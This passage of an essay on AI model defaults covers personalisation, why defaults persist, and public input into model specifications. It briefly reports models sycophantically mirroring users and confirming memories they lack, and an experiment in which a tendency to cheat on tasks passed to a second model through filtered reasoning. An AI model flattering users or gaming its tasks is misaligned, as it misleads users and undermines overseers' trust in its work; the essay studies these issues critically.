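*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were generally associated with more agreement, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model wrote poor profiles. Information about the user didn't increase agreement in GPT-5.1 either. The study suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user, which is avoidable. A model can remember that the baker is an optimist and use this to explain the rent problem in a way she will listen to, without agreeing that there is no problem. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for excessive personalisation, also covers cases where a model confirms memories of the user that it doesn't have.

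The loss of common ground would take longer to notice. Sarkar (2026), in *Filter Babel*, imagines a woman, Maya, who adores a novelist nobody else has heard of, because a system invented him for her alone. She can't discuss his books with anyone. The same could happen to news and political argument. The position paper in favour of personalisation concedes that people may lose a shared reality if differently personalised systems handle all their information, and it proposes "bounded personalization", with explicit requirements for diversity.

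The purpose of an answer suggests how far a model should adapt it to the user. A model can adapt its explanations, and its answers on matters that affect only the user, while keeping facts, serious risks and the main arguments in a dispute the same for everyone. This keeps most of the benefit of adapting, although people will dispute the boundary where they disagree about the facts.

### Why today's defaults may last

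A poor default matters less if developers will correct it in the next model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that many defaults will persist in later models, and describes four ways this could happen.

Models can pass habits on directly through training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, and filtering may not catch everything. In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks and kept only the reasoning from attempts where it hadn't cheated. A second model trained on that reasoning still picked up the tendency to cheat. New models are also trained on what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT", and may come to behave as described.

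Companies have their own reasons to keep existing defaults. A specification is a compromise among lawyers, engineers and executives, and reopening it takes time. Billions of conversations have exposed most of the current behaviour's faults, while a new version would bring unknown ones. Forethought worries most about a period of very rapid AI progress, when people under pressure might give a far more capable system the old rules because they were available.

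Users and other businesses also come to rely on a default. The protests over GPT-4o show how attached users can get to a model's manner. Businesses build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests or format answers in a certain way, and they might have to change that software if the model changed. Finally, a well-known default can become a public norm. If people expect chatbots to be impartial about politicians, a company that made its model loyal to one of them would face an outcry.

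That last example shows that persistence can be useful. Forethought also acknowledges that developers can probably train away a narrow habit once they notice it, and that reliance only protects behaviour in uses that already exist. The record so far is consistent with this. The tools coding agents choose most often have changed within months, and OpenAI dropped most of the Spec's guidance on style in one update. The argument that defaults persist is stronger for broad attitudes and for defaults that nobody has noticed, but in those cases it rests more on reasoning than on measurements.

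Forethought makes three suggestions. Developers can choose behaviour that would still be good in much more capable systems, though Forethought finds few clear examples beyond honesty and impartiality. They can prepare for changes by writing alternative specifications, building the training data and tests in advance, and trying the new behaviour in small deployments. They can also watch for "wet cement" moments, Forethought's term for when a new ability arrives and nobody has settled how models should use it. One example is how an agent should treat people it deals with on a user's behalf. If bakers' agents start negotiating with millers' agents next year, how the first version handles bluffing could become standard practice.

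### Who should decide

Developers currently make most decisions about defaults. They can act quickly, test the results and take responsibility for the product, and minor choices such as button shapes don't need a public vote. Their discretion is harder to defend when values are contested, because users didn't choose the people making the decisions.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve the public in choosing defaults. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive requests and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed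 some and rejected others.

The 80% agreement is encouraging but hard to interpret. The ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with people may partly reflect that training rather than the Spec. All the participants could read English, and they judged answers without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI also didn't ask them whether its final proposals matched what they meant. It consulted the participants but kept control of the final decisions throughout.

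A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the participants' own criteria for good answers, around 15,000 of them for 986 requests. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted Islamic context. A condensed version keeps up to four compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. Scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of comparisons, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. A company that collects public input therefore still has to choose between standards, and if it averages the answers, it is again choosing what most people prefer.

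Public input can change a model in useful ways. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained a model on principles supplied by members of the public. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for different value systems. Users could then choose among them, though most would probably keep whichever set they were given first.

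An essay published by Bot Populi proposes requiring providers to measure and disclose what their models treat as standard. Its author asked a model for a story about "a significant holiday", without naming a country, and got one about Thanksgiving. Such defaults are harder to debate publicly than what a television channel shows, because a chatbot answers each person in private. Anyone who complains about an omission can also be shown a counterexample, because the model will produce one on request. The essay rejects the reply that users can ask for diversity, since some people would then have to say who they are every time, while others already match what the model treats as normal.

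Disclosure would work with any of the seven standards, so providers could start before anyone agrees on which is right. A provider could send "Build a website for my bakery" to each new model 1,000 times in each of several languages and publish how many sites had photo descriptions, trackers or a framework. The margin of error for each language would be at most about three percentage points. Because a provider could pick the requests on which its model looks best, someone outside the company should choose at least some of them, including requests whose defaults nobody has complained about yet.
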